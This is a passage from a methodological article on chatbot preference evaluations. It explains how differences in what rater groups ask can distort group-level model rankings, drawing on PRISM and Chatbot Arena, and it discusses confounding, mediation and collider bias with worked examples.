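# Separating who the raters are from what they ask in preference evaluations of chatbots

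## How prompts written by participants enter a chatbot ranking

A preference evaluation compares chatbots by asking people which answers they like better. Most benchmarks instead score a model's answers against an answer key, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no key. For example, nobody can look up the right way to advise a man whose friends have let him down, or the right tone for explaining why people disagree about abortion. So the evaluator shows people answers from several models and uses their judgements to rank the models from most to least preferred.

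The evaluator can draw up a fixed list of prompts, the messages that the models answer, or the people who rate the answers can write the prompts themselves. When the raters write the prompts, the evaluation is participant-driven. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in May 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt on a subject of their choice and reads answers side by side from two models that the site has picked, without knowing which models they are. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a draw, or rejects both as bad. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports over 240,000 votes after several months of operation, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million.

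A ranking of this kind pools all the voters. Some evaluators also want to know whether model preferences differ between, for instance, people over 55 and people under 25, or Americans and Africans. To find out, they need to sort raters into rater groups, which are sets of people who share a recorded attribute such as age band, gender or region. The PRISM dataset is the best-documented attempt to let a varied set of people write their own prompts while recording in detail who they were.

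### How PRISM collected its data

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants online. Two large samples roughly matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and smaller ones covered other parts of the world. Collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023, so the models date from that autumn and their ranking is now out of date. The procedure still matters because the difficulty with group rankings arises from it.

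Participants first filled in a survey that asked for their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, country of birth and country of residence. It also asked them to describe their values and how they thought a chatbot should behave. Raters can be grouped only because an identifier links each participant's survey answers to all of their later ratings. Of the 1,500 participants, 104 stopped after the survey and 1,396 went on to talk to the models.

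Before each conversation, the participant chose one of three conversation types. In an unguided conversation, participants could talk about anything. In a values guided conversation, they were to raise something important to them or representative of their values, such as work, religion, family or politics. In a controversy guided conversation, they were to raise something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. Participants were told to have two conversations of each type, six in all. Beyond this guidance, they had no list of topics and no example to copy. They typed the opening prompt, the first message of the conversation, in their own words.

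The software then sent the opening prompt to four models drawn at random from a pool of 21. The participant saw up to four answers, since any model that failed or took longer than 30 seconds was excluded. Under each answer was a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number, because Kirk and colleagues feared that a visible score would anchor the next one. They also instructed the models to keep to about 50 words, so that length would not influence the ratings or tire the raters. Most models exceeded this limit, and the average answer was 89 words long.

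After this first exchange, only the model with the highest score continued the conversation. At each later turn it gave two versions of its reply, and the participant rated both. The four models therefore competed only on the opening prompt, which the participant chose, and the paper's rankings are based on that first round of ratings.

The study produced 8,011 conversations, and the average participant rated about 14 of the 21 models. The conversation types were uneven because some people lost count of them (the interface displayed a running total but no tally for each type), misread the instructions or had technical trouble, so Kirk and colleagues marked out a balanced subset. They kept participants who had at least one conversation of every type, and took either three or six conversations from each participant, with the types in equal numbers. The main rankings use the resulting 6,669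 conversations from 1,246 people. The balancing stops one group from having, say, more controversy guided conversations than another, but it does not control which subjects people raise within a type. Two people can both follow the controversy instruction, one by asking about abortion and the other by asking about the war in Gaza.

Kirk and colleagues deliberately let participants choose what to discuss. They wanted a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use, and they wanted participants to be able to say in their own words what mattered to them. One of their three research questions was also whether different people start different discussions, which they could not have answered with a fixed list of prompts. They acknowledged that free choice "complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power". This tradeoff seems reasonable for a dataset meant to serve many purposes, but it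 is worse for a reader who wants to know only whether two groups have different tastes in answers.

### From ratings to a ranking

Suppose a participant scores four answers 82, 79, 60 and 31. These make six pairs, and the answer with the higher score wins each pair unless the two scores are within five points of each other. Kirk and colleagues treat those pairs as ties and enter each tie as one win for each side. Here 82 and 79 tie, and the other five pairs each have a winner. The margin allows for imprecise use of the slider. In a few dozen cases, two or more models returned identical answers, and the participant's scores for them differed by 5.8 points on average, though the median gap was only 1. Across PRISM, the procedure gives 42,306 paired comparisons. A model's win rate over another is the share of comparisons between them that it wins.

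Comparing models in pairs removes some differences between raters and between prompts. A generous rater who scores everything near 80 and a severe one who scores everything near 20 can contribute the same wins. A prompt that is too hard for every model lowers all four scores but may not change their order. Pairing also discards information. Kirk and colleagues point out that a person who gives low scores may be severe, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly, and PRISM's ratings are not enough to tell which. Pairing cannot remove the effect of a prompt that suits one model better than another, because that effect changes which model wins.

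Kirk and colleagues then turned the wins into a single ranking using Pairwise Rank Centrality, which they adapted in part from Negahban, Oh and Shah's *Rank Centrality* (2012). The method can be described as an imaginary walker moving among the models. At each step, the walker picks another model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to that model's win rate over the current one, otherwise staying put. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run. A model scores well by beating many others, or by beating others that do well themselves. With only two models, the score is just the win rate, apart from a small correction for sparse data.

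According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Chatbot Arena has computed its ratings with Elo, the chess rating system, and with the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot a strength, and the gap between two strengths predicts how often one chatbot beats the other. When Kirk and colleagues ran several methods on PRISM, the top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed, though models in the middle swapped places. All these methods use a list of wins and losses that doesn't include what each prompt was about.

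To rank models for one group of raters, such as American participants, the analyst keeps only that group's ratings and repeats the calculation used for the overall ranking. The analyst then compares each model's place in the group's ranking with its place in the overall one. Kirk and colleagues did this for several groupings, and some models moved by several places.

Filtering the raters in a participant-driven evaluation changes both who judges the models and which prompts the models are judged on, because removing raters also removes their prompts. Models are drawn at random, so within any group no model systematically gets easier prompts (failed calls aside), and the comparison between two models is fair for the prompts that group wrote. But the random draw doesn't control who writes which prompt, so two groups can give quite different sets of prompts to the same 21 models.

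### Men, women and aliens

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case in which men ask more about aliens than women do, and gpt-4, one of OpenAI's models in the pool, has little information about extraterrestrial life. Men's ratings would then lower gpt-4's place in the men's ranking, and readers would conclude that men dislike gpt-4, even though a woman who asked about aliens might have rated it just as low. Kirk and colleagues offer no evidence that men have this interest or that gpt-4 has this gap.

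In this example with invented numbers, gpt-4 faces a single rival, and each opening prompt is either about aliens or about something else. A group's topic mix is the share of its prompts on each topic. Gpt-4's overall win rate in a group is the average of its win rates on the two topics, weighted by the group's topic mix. For the men in the table, this is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60%, or 48%.

| Rater group | Prompts about aliens | gpt-4's win rate on aliens | gpt-4's win rate on the rest | Overall win rate |
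|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Women with the same tastes as the men | 10% | 20% | 60% | 56% |
| Women who like gpt-4 less than the men do | 10% | 12% | 52% | 48% |

In the first two rows, men and women agree exactly on each topic, yet gpt-4 loses to its rival in the men's ranking and beats it in the women's. The whole difference comes from what people asked. The last row is in some ways more troubling, because the women there rate gpt-4 eight points lower than the men do on each topic, yet the overall figures are identical. Unequal prompts can create a disagreement between groups or hide one, so finding no gap between two group rankings does not show that the groups want the same answers.

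In this illustration, the distortion appears only when the groups have different topic mixes and the gap between the two models changes with the topic. Statisticians call the second condition a topic-by-model interaction. If men asked about aliens more often but gpt-4 did as well against its rival there as on other topics, the extra questions would not change its win rate. Its win rate would fall equally in both groups if it did very badly on aliens but men and women asked about them equally often.

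The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A developer who believes that men dislike a model's manner may try to change that manner. But if men rate the model lower because they ask about aliens and it answers those questions poorly, the remedy is to improve its knowledge of aliens, which will also help women who ask about them.

In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues let random samples of participants, such as 100 American men, choose a favourite model for everyone, then measured how well that choice suited other people, such as American participants who were not men. Samples from one group often chose less well for outsiders. Kirk and colleagues give two reasons why samples from different groups could lead to different results. The groups may have different preferences even within the same type of conversation, or they may have different conversations and so pick models that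 are good at those. They write that they cannot separate these two explanations with this experiment alone.

Public arenas have the same structure as PRISM, since visitors type whatever they like and each vote records a judgement on a prompt the voter chose. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's questions were diverse enough to tell models apart and that its votes agreed well with those of experts. This supports the overall ranking, but within a diverse pool the young can still ask different questions from the old. Researchers also continue to report results by group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared 28 models using "naturalistic" conversations from 23,404 people, sampled across 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* lists "user-driven scenarios" among the pillars of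 the method, which suggests that participants had at least some say in what they asked. With samples of that size, chance affects a group's ranking far less than it did in PRISM. But if the groups ask different questions, a larger sample only measures the combined effect of taste and topic more precisely.

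## Deciding which difference between groups to measure

An evaluator comparing two groups of raters should decide which of two differences to measure before analyzing the data. Both are model A's win rate over model B in one group minus A's win rate over B in the other. For the as-used difference, each group rates answers to the prompts it chose, while for the same-prompt difference, both groups rate answers to the same prompts. Anyone with the data from PRISM or a public arena can compute as-used differences directly. Because people in those data mostly rated answers to their own questions, the same-prompt difference requires either a different study or an adjustment that rests on assumptions.

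### What each difference is good for

The as-used difference can be nonzero even when the same-prompt difference is zero, as the example about aliens suggested. In an example with a larger gap, every prompt is either controversial or everyday. In both groups, A beats B in 40% of comparisons on controversial prompts and in 70% on everyday ones. Controversial prompts make up 80% of group 1's prompts and 20% of group 2's. A's win rate is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46% in group 1, and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 70% = 64% in group 2, so group 1's favourite is B and group 2's is A. The as-used difference is 18 percentage points, but the same-prompt difference is zero because the two groups vote alike on each kind of prompt.

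A company choosing between these two models for group 1 should choose B, regardless of why B wins. People in group 1 mostly bring controversial questions, which B handles better, so they will be happier with B as long as they keep asking them. If the company instead ran a same-prompt study, learned that the groups agree, and gave everybody model A, it would serve group 1 worse.

The same-prompt difference matters when the claim is about taste, as when a developer wants to train a separate version of a chatbot on one group's ratings, or a researcher wants to write that the young like blunter answers than the old do. In the example, neither group has a separate taste for a developer to train on. A better option, which the two overall win rates don't show, is to send each prompt to the model that handles its kind well, whoever wrote it. With B answering the controversial prompts and A the everyday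 ones, group 1 would get the answer it prefers in 62% of comparisons, against 54% with B alone, and group 2 in 68%, against 64% with A alone.

An as-used difference also goes out of date when people change what they ask. In the example, A falls behind B once controversial prompts make up more than two thirds of a group's prompts. If group 1 cut its share of controversial prompts from 80% to 60%, A would win 52% of comparisons and become the group's favourite, even if its members judged every answer as they did before.

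For the same reason, "as used" means as used in the study that produced the data. PRISM's instructions steered people towards values and controversy in two of the three conversation types, and Kirk and colleagues found that such topics were correspondingly common. The models' ranking varied with the conversation type. One open model, zephyr-7b, did well in controversy guided conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. The balanced subset has the same people in every type, so a different set of raters cannot explain the change. Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to data from Chatbot Arena, where people ask more about coding and practical tasks, and OpenAI's gpt models did much better there than in PRISM. They list the difference in topics as a possible reason, along with PRISM's more varied sample and the different incentives.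 A company choosing a model for a homework app would therefore learn rather little from a group's favourite in PRISM, even though "as used" is the right kind of difference for its decision.

Either the same-prompt difference or the as-used difference can be the right one to measure, depending on the purpose. Researchers on health inequality face a similar choice. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls the background variables that a researcher adjusts for when defining a gap between groups "allowable", and argues that choosing them depends on a judgement about fairness and on what the measure is for. His example is blood pressure control among Black and white patients in the United States. Black patients are typically younger, and blood pressure becomes harder to control with age, so a raw comparison hides part of their disadvantage and adjusting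 for age is reasonable. Barriers to care also make chronic conditions such as diabetes more common among Black patients, but a health system can respond with specialists and tailored treatment. If it doesn't, that failure is part of the inequity, so a researcher may reasonably not adjust for these conditions. But Jackson warns that if an outside body scores clinics on their disparities without adjusting for existing illness, clinics may start to avoid complicated patients, so adjustment is the better choice for that purpose.

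Whether to adjust for topic depends on similar considerations. A developer that wants to know whether its model serves older people as well as younger ones should not adjust for the subjects older people raise, because it can improve the model on those subjects. If it wants to know instead whether older people like a different manner of answering, it should compare the groups on the same prompts. Both figures can be correct, as 18 points and zero are in the example.

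The same-prompt difference also depends on which prompts are used. If religious and secular raters agree about recipes and disagree about prayer, their same-prompt difference will be small on recipe questions and large on questions about prayer, and neither set of questions is inherently the right one. Jackson uses the distribution of the allowable variables in both groups combined. That is a sensible default, but anyone who reports a same-prompt difference should say which prompts or topic mix it refers to.

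Researchers seldom state which difference their published group results measure. Petrova and colleagues report that age divided their raters more than ethnicity or political affiliation did, and that Google's gemini-2.5-pro rose with age to first place among older people in both the United States and the United Kingdom. To the extent that participants chose what to ask, this is an as-used difference. It would then be a fair reason to offer that model to older users who ask similar things, but a weaker reason to think that they like its style. Petrova and colleagues also found that ties became more common with age, from 9.7% of comparisons among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. They describe this as indecisiveness, and it may be, but ties would also become more common if older participants asked more questions that all the models answer in much the same way.

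### What cancels when a rater compares two answers

A little algebra makes clear which influences a comparison of two answers removes. Treat the score that a person gives to one answer as a sum of five terms, plus chance:

score = rater + prompt + model + group-by-model + topic-by-model

The rater term is how generous or severe the person is in general. The prompt term is how high or low all models tend to score on that prompt. The model term is the model's general standing. The group-by-model term is the extra liking or dislike the rater's group has for that model. The topic-by-model term is how much better or worse the model does on this topic than it usually does, relative to the other models.

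Now let one person score A's and B's answers to one prompt, and subtract:

score of A − score of B = (model A − model B) + (group's liking for A − group's liking for B) + (A's fit to the topic − B's fit to the topic)

The rater and prompt terms are the same in both scores, so they cancel when the scores are compared. A generous rater and a severe one can therefore contribute the same wins.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the same result for the models that developers fit to preference data. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives a strength, called a reward, to each answer instead of each chatbot. Adding to every reward an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the gaps between answers to the same prompt or the probability of any recorded choice. An analyst therefore cannot learn from paired choices how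 much a prompt raises all the rewards, and doesn't need to know this if the only goal is to compare models.

Subtracting one score from the other does not remove the topic-by-model term, because a topic that suits A better than B adds a different amount to each score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think this is the usual case and that a prompt seldom shifts the scores of all answers equally. In their example, readers want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A terse model may then beat a wordy one on summaries and lose to it on stories, even when one person carefully compares the two models' answers to each prompt.

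When an analyst averages these gaps over everything a group asked, the topic-by-model term becomes an average weighted by the group's topic mix. If the mixes differ, the as-used difference includes both this term and the group-by-model term. On equal prompts, the topic-by-model term cancels between groups, leaving only the group-by-model term. In the example of controversial and everyday prompts, the groups' own preferences did not differ, so all 18 points came from the topics.

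Raw mean scores are worse than paired comparisons because neither the rater term nor the prompt term cancels. If one group is more generous and scores everything 20 points higher, A's mean is 20 points higher in that group regardless of how either group feels about A. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than orderings are. PRISM's random draw of models keeps comparisons within a group fair, but it does not help when comparing A's mean score between groups.

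The equation simplifies in two ways. First, it gives a group the same extra liking for a model on every topic, which would be false for the religious and secular raters who disagree only about prayer. Describing their ratings would need a further term for the combination of group, topic and model, and there would be no single same-prompt difference to estimate. Second, it lets members of a group differ only in severity, although two people of the same age can have quite different likings for a particular model. Those personal likings do not cancel either, and they bias the estimate when they are correlated with the topics people choose.

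### Confounder or mediator

Whether an analyst should hold topic fixed is a causal question, and researchers who study preference data appear to answer it the opposite way from those who study group inequality.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat an evaluation somewhat like a drug trial. The treatment is the text a person sees, which consists of a prompt and two answers, and the outcome is which answer the person prefers. They want to predict people's preferences for texts that nobody has rated yet, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. In a drug trial, comparing treated and untreated patients is fair only if nothing that affects recovery also affected who got the drug. Likewise, comparing texts is fair only if no trait of the raters affects both the texts they see and their preferences. Such a trait is called a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the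 requirement is about "who scores the texts and not their contents".

In their example, medical experts are more likely than untrained users to ask about niche topics, and the answers they get are complex and full of jargon. Experts are also more inclined to like such answers. If a developer pools the ratings without knowing who is an expert, answers full of jargon will look popular, largely because the people who saw them like jargon. The developer may then wrongly expect laypeople to like them too.

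Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw two causal diagrams to show where the problem comes from. When people write their own prompts, one arrow runs from the user's trait to the prompt and another from the trait to the ratings. When a researcher assigns prompts at random, only the arrow to the ratings remains, and the same-prompt difference measures the effect it represents. Experts may still prefer jargon, but they now see the same range of prompts as laypeople, so a difference between the two groups' ratings reflects their preferences. If the researcher cannot randomise but has recorded who is an expert, they can instead analyse experts and laypeople separately, but this works only where both groups have rated every kind of text in question (the overlap condition).

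A trait that nobody recorded is harder to deal with. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) leaves unobserved confounding in preference data to further research, and describes it as especially problematic when ratings are missing for reasons other than chance. In a participant-driven evaluation, most of the ratings needed for a same-prompt comparison are missing for such reasons. Someone who never asks about aliens rates no answers about them, and people who aren't interested in aliens may also have different tastes in answers from those who are.

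So far, the user's trait looks like a nuisance. Someone who compares rater groups starts from the other end, because for them the trait is the thing under study. A participant was over 55, or came from Africa, long before typing anything. Membership of the group influences the choice of topic, and the topic influences which model does better. Topic is then a mediator, a step on one of the routes by which group membership affects the ratings:

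group → topic → rating

group → rating

The as-used difference includes both routes. Holding topic fixed blocks the upper route and so removes a real part of that difference.

Textbook advice warns against controlling for a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use a series of small diagrams to examine when an analyst should control for a variable, meaning hold it fixed. Controlling for a mediator, they write, will "block the very effect we want to estimate". Grätz (2022), in *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, calls the resulting error overcontrol bias and finds it in research on how parents pass on advantages to their children. Parents with more education tend to get better jobs, and those jobs help their children. A researcher who controls for the parents' occupation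 therefore leaves out the part of education's effect that comes through their jobs. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, gives the general rule that analysts should adjust for confounders but not for mediators.

This advice applies when the analyst wants the total effect, here the as-used difference. An evaluator who wants to measure differences in taste controls for topic on purpose, to exclude the part of the effect that runs through it. Whether this is overcontrol depends on which quantity the evaluator set out to measure.

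Both readings use the same causal arrows, from the trait to the prompt, from the prompt to the ratings, and from the trait directly to the ratings. Whether topic is a confounder or a mediator depends on which effect is being measured. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask how the text affects the ratings, which makes the trait a confounder. Someone comparing groups wants to know how the trait affects the ratings, and the prompt is then a mediator. When Kirk and colleagues write that differences in preference between models are "confounded" by topics and by the models' aptitude for them, their wording suits a reader who wants to measure taste. For a reader choosing a model for men, men's hypothetical interest in aliens is part of what makes a model suit them, so there is no reason to remove its effect.

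Health researchers have had a similar dispute about race and socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that the same regression can be interpreted in two ways. If a researcher regards socioeconomic position as a confounder, the racial gap that remains after adjusting for it is an effect of race without that confounding. If the researcher regards it as a mediator, the remaining gap is the direct effect of race, the part that does not pass through socioeconomic position. The review adds that timing can help decide between the two, since socioeconomic position at birth and in adulthood play different roles.

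In chatbot evaluations, attributes like age band or region of birth clearly come before a rater's choice of topic. The order is less clear for groups that people join through their behaviour. For instance, PRISM recorded how often participants used chatbots, so an analyst could compare daily users with occasional ones. But some people may use a chatbot every day because they write software and it is good at helping with code. In that case, their interest in the topic came first and led them into the group. Topic would then be partly a confounder in the ordinary sense, even for someone asking about the effect of the group, and the raw gap would overstate or understate the effect of frequent use.

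Experimenters can't assign age or birthplace, so some readers will object to talk of the "effect" of either. *On causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) considers several things that the "effect of race" could mean when a regression also controls for other variables. Jackson avoids much of this difficulty because his question doesn't involve changing anyone's race. He asks how the gap in blood pressure control would change if doctors' treatment decisions no longer differed by race among patients who are alike in the relevant respects. A chatbot evaluator can take the same approach more easily, because they can actually give both groups the same prompts. Readers can understand the same-prompt difference even if they doubt that age causes anything.

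### When holding topic fixed adds bias

An evaluator who wants the same-prompt difference but has only prompts that people chose for themselves can sort the prompts by topic and compare the groups within each topic. This can bring the result closer to the same-prompt difference, and in the example of controversial and everyday prompts it would recover that difference exactly. But the people who chose a topic may not be typical of their group, so their ratings may differ from those the whole group would give if assigned that topic.

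An invented case shows the danger. Half of the older raters and half of the younger ones follow politics closely. Raters who follow politics prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, and the others do in 40%, regardless of age or topic. Older raters write political prompts 40% of the time if they follow politics and 10% of the time if they don't. Younger raters write them 60% of the time in either case. The dataset contains age and topic, but nobody asked participants whether they follow politics.

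| Rater group | Topic | Share of prompts from people who follow politics | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Politics | 80% | 64% |
| Older | Everything else | 40% | 52% |
| Older | All prompts | 50% | 55% |
| Younger | Politics | 50% | 55% |
| Younger | Everything else | 50% | 55% |
| Younger | All prompts | 50% | 55% |

Over all prompts, A wins 55% of comparisons in each group, so the as-used difference is zero. A would also win 55% in each group if the evaluator gave everyone the same prompts, so the same-prompt difference is zero too. But A's win rate is nine points higher among older raters than among younger ones on political prompts, and three points lower on the rest. If the analyst gives the two topics equal weight, A scores 58% among older raters and 55% among younger ones. This adjustment creates a false difference of three points, where the unadjusted comparison correctly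 showed none.

The gap appears because an older person who asks about politics is probably someone who follows it, while a younger person who asks about it is no more likely to follow it than any other young person. By comparing old and young within political prompts, the analyst mostly compares people who follow politics with a half-and-half mixture. The causal diagram is

group → topic ← unrecorded trait → rating

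and a variable with two arrows pointing into it, as topic has here, is a collider. As long as the analyst ignores topic, group and trait are unrelated in this example and nothing flows along that path. Once the analyst holds topic fixed, group and trait become related within each topic, and the trait's influence on the ratings looks like an influence of the group. Cinelli and colleagues include this pattern among their bad controls. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, call it a central problem for causal inference, and one that researchers can find hard to recognise in practice.

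The size and sign of the bias depend on how strongly group and trait each affect the choice of topic, and on how strongly the trait affects taste. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) studies both for variables with two values, partly because an analyst has to judge whether controlling for a variable will do more good than harm. In the invented case, the trait strongly affects topic choice among older people but has no effect among younger ones. If the effect had been equally weak in both groups, the false gap would have been small, and a large real imbalance in topics might still have justified the adjustment. With real data the analyst can't fill in the table's third column, so deciding whether to adjust means judging what sort of people raise which subjects.

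Topic can be both a mediator and a collider. According to Grätz, an analyst can then get a correct direct effect only by also holding fixed every variable that links the mediator to the outcome, which is impossible if some of them are unrecorded. PRISM's survey answers about values give an analyst more information than most datasets do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for the reasons behind their preferences, or inferring their aims from background information. Such measures help only to the extent that they capture the trait that matters, which an analyst can rarely determine.

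Recording the trait does not always solve the problem either. If people come to follow politics more closely as they get older, controlling for how closely they follow it removes part of the difference in taste between old and young. Grätz notes that this reintroduces overcontrol. The same-prompt difference should include that part, because even if both groups were given the same prompts, the older raters' greater interest in politics would still affect which answers they liked.

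Randomly assigning prompts avoids this problem, because neither a rater's group nor any hidden trait can then influence the topic. In the invented case, half of the people in each group who rate answers to political prompts would follow politics, and the nine-point gap would vanish. When raters choose their own prompts, a within-topic comparison estimates the same-prompt difference only if we assume that no unrecorded trait strongly affects both what people ask and what they like. The as-used difference doesn't need that assumption, because we compute it without sorting the ratings by topic.

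## Testing whether topics could explain a group difference

Sorting ratings by topic can add bias as well as remove it, so it makes sense to check first whether topics could explain the gap between two groups. As the aliens example showed, topics can explain the gap only if the groups ask about different things and how well one model does against the other depends on the topic. If either condition fails, the composition part of the as-used difference (the part due to unequal topic mixes) is zero, and there is nothing to adjust. An evaluator can test both conditions with the prompts and ratings already collected.

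### Do the groups ask about different things?

The evaluator first has to assign each prompt a topic. Kirk and colleagues did this automatically for PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts. They left out later messages because these depend partly on the model's replies. They acknowledge that this may make people's conversations look more alike than they were. A conversation that opens with "Hello" can turn to any topic, and opponents and supporters of abortion often open with the same neutral question.

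To sort the prompts into topics, the researchers first used a sentence-embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. UMAP then compressed each list to 20 numbers in a way meant to keep similar prompts close together. Finally, the clustering method HDBSCAN identified dense clusters of at least 80 prompts (about 1% of the total), which became the topics. OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo named the topics from their most characteristic words and most central prompts, and the researchers checked the names by hand.

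The clustering produced 22 topics, including job search (448 prompts), religion (441), elections (401) and one of the smaller topics, wars around the world (84). HDBSCAN can leave prompts unassigned, and about 30% of them ended up without a topic. Some prompts also fit their topics poorly. Job search includes a request for lessons in betting on horses, and the weather topic includes a question about when Blackpool turns on its Christmas lights.

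With topics in hand, Kirk and colleagues calculated an over-representation factor for each group and topic:

over-representation factor = (group's prompts on the topic / all prompts on the topic) / group's share of the sample

A factor of 1 means that the group contributes to the topic in proportion to its size. Women wrote 168 of the 286 prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 59%, and made up 48% of the sample, so their factor is about 1.2. The factor is unreliable for small groups. Non-binary participants wrote only 14 of those 286 prompts, although these were a fifth of all the prompts they wrote.

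The factor is also calculated for one attribute at a time. If the older participants in a sample are more often religious than the younger ones, a high factor for older people on the topic of religion might reflect their faith more than their age. Kirk and colleagues therefore also ran a regression for each of the 22 topics. The outcome was 1 if a prompt fell under the topic and 0 if it did not, and the predictors were gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and conversation type. Each coefficient is the difference in the probability of raising the topic between a group and its base group, with the other attributes held equal. The base groups were men, people aged 18 to 24, people born in the United States, White participants and the non-religious. Because one person's six prompts are not independent, the researchers calculated the margins of error by participant.

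Of the regressions' 638 coefficients for demographic groups, 73 (11.4%) were significant at the 99% level, where chance alone would produce about six. This comparison is only rough because the results are not independent. The same people appear in every regression, and each prompt can fall under only one topic. Still, chance is a poor explanation for more than ten times the expected number, so the first link holds in PRISM.

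Some of the differences are plausible. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did. Participants aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and less about relationships and finding work. People from almost every region asked about abortion less often than Americans. Participants born in the Middle East were much more likely to ask about the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% gave their religion as Jewish, so the regression can hardly separate the effects of region, nationality and religion.

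The instructions influenced topics too. Of the 44 coefficients for conversation type, 37 were significant (calculated by subtraction from the published totals). That share is much higher than for the demographic groups, partly because each conversation type covers about a third of the prompts while some groups are tiny. This influence is a reason to check that two groups followed each instruction equally often before comparing their topics.

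### Many differences, little prediction

The same regressions explain very little of what any one person asked. Their R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for, averaged 0.03 across the 22 topics. It ranged from 0.008 for questions about AI and machine learning to 0.11 for managing relationships. These figures include the effect of conversation type, so the demographic attributes alone explain even less.

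Groups differ on many topics even though group membership predicts little about whether a given prompt falls under a topic. R² measures how well the predictors separate individual prompts on a topic from other prompts, and most people in any group will not raise any given topic. Suppose that 4% of one group's prompts are about travel and 2% of another's, with the same number of prompts from each. The first group asks about travel twice as often, and with a few thousand prompts the difference would be clearly significant. Yet R² would be about 0.003, because 96% of the first group's prompts are about something else.

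A low R² is therefore no reason to dismiss topics as an explanation. In the invented example, 30% of the men's prompts and 10% of the women's were about aliens. With equal numbers of prompts from each group, gender would explain only about 6% of the variation in whether a prompt was about aliens, but the difference in topics still produced an eight-point gap between the two win rates. A group's ranking averages over thousands of prompts, so individual variation largely cancels out, while a modest difference in topic shares remains. A large number of significant coefficients doesn't show that topics matter a great deal either, because in a large enough dataset, differences far too small to change any ranking will be statistically significant.

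For the same reason, the fact that individuals have different interests is weak evidence that groups do. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations from 2023. They studied the 115 of its 13,383 users who had cast at least 25 votes each. They fitted one set of topics to everybody's prompts and averaged each user's prompts into a topic profile. The profiles varied widely. One user wrote mostly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. But the data don't include age or gender, and two rater groups could contain much the same mix of specialists and generalists.

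Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each user. These personal rankings agreed only moderately with the overall ranking under Elo (an average correlation of 0.43) and hardly at all under the Bradley-Terry model (0.04). They interpret this as a sign that people's preferences diverge sharply from the average, but noise could produce much of the same pattern. The average user wrote 59 distinct prompts, and 20 models make 190 pairs, so a typical user never compared most of the pairs. Even someone with perfectly average tastes would get an erratic ranking from so few votes.

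Another test by Gârbacea and colleagues comes closer to connecting topics with preferences. A neural network given users' topics and writing style predicted their model ratings better than the average user's ratings did, with an error of 0.45 against 0.69 for Elo and 0.51 for Bradley-Terry. However, the test set had only 18 users, and they chose the network's design based on its performance on those same 18. The result also doesn't separate the effect of topic from that of style.

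Recent data on ordinary chatbot use suggest which groups to check first. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that younger users concentrated on education and programming, while older users turned more to finance, content creation and religion. Some topics were also more common among men or among women, but none of the gender differences it lists survived statistical correction. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) finds age differences even within health questions. In Brazil, questions about symptoms made up 14.9% of the health questions from users aged 18 to 25 and 21.6% of those from users aged 36 and over. Questions about fitness and emotional wellbeing were more common among younger users. Some of the older groups were very small (36 users in India and 21 in Pakistan), so the study treats its age patterns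 as tendencies.

On this evidence, topics are more likely to differ by age than by gender. Age also divided raters most in the study by Petrova and colleagues, so their age result most needs this check.

General usage data cannot replace the evaluation's own prompts, because people ask different questions on a site for comparing models. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and that programming was a relatively small share. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Defines "Best"?* that about 30% of prompts in Chatbot Arena's votes from April to July 2025 concerned programming and software development. Older people who vote on such a site may ask very different questions from older people who use ChatGPT at home.

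### Does the topic change which model wins?

For two models, the test of the second link is to calculate A's win rate over B within each topic and see whether it changes by more than chance would allow. With many models, it is easier to build the topic into the ranking method. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a chatbot's strength depends on the prompt:

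strength of a model on a prompt = the model's base strength + the model's adjustment for that kind of prompt

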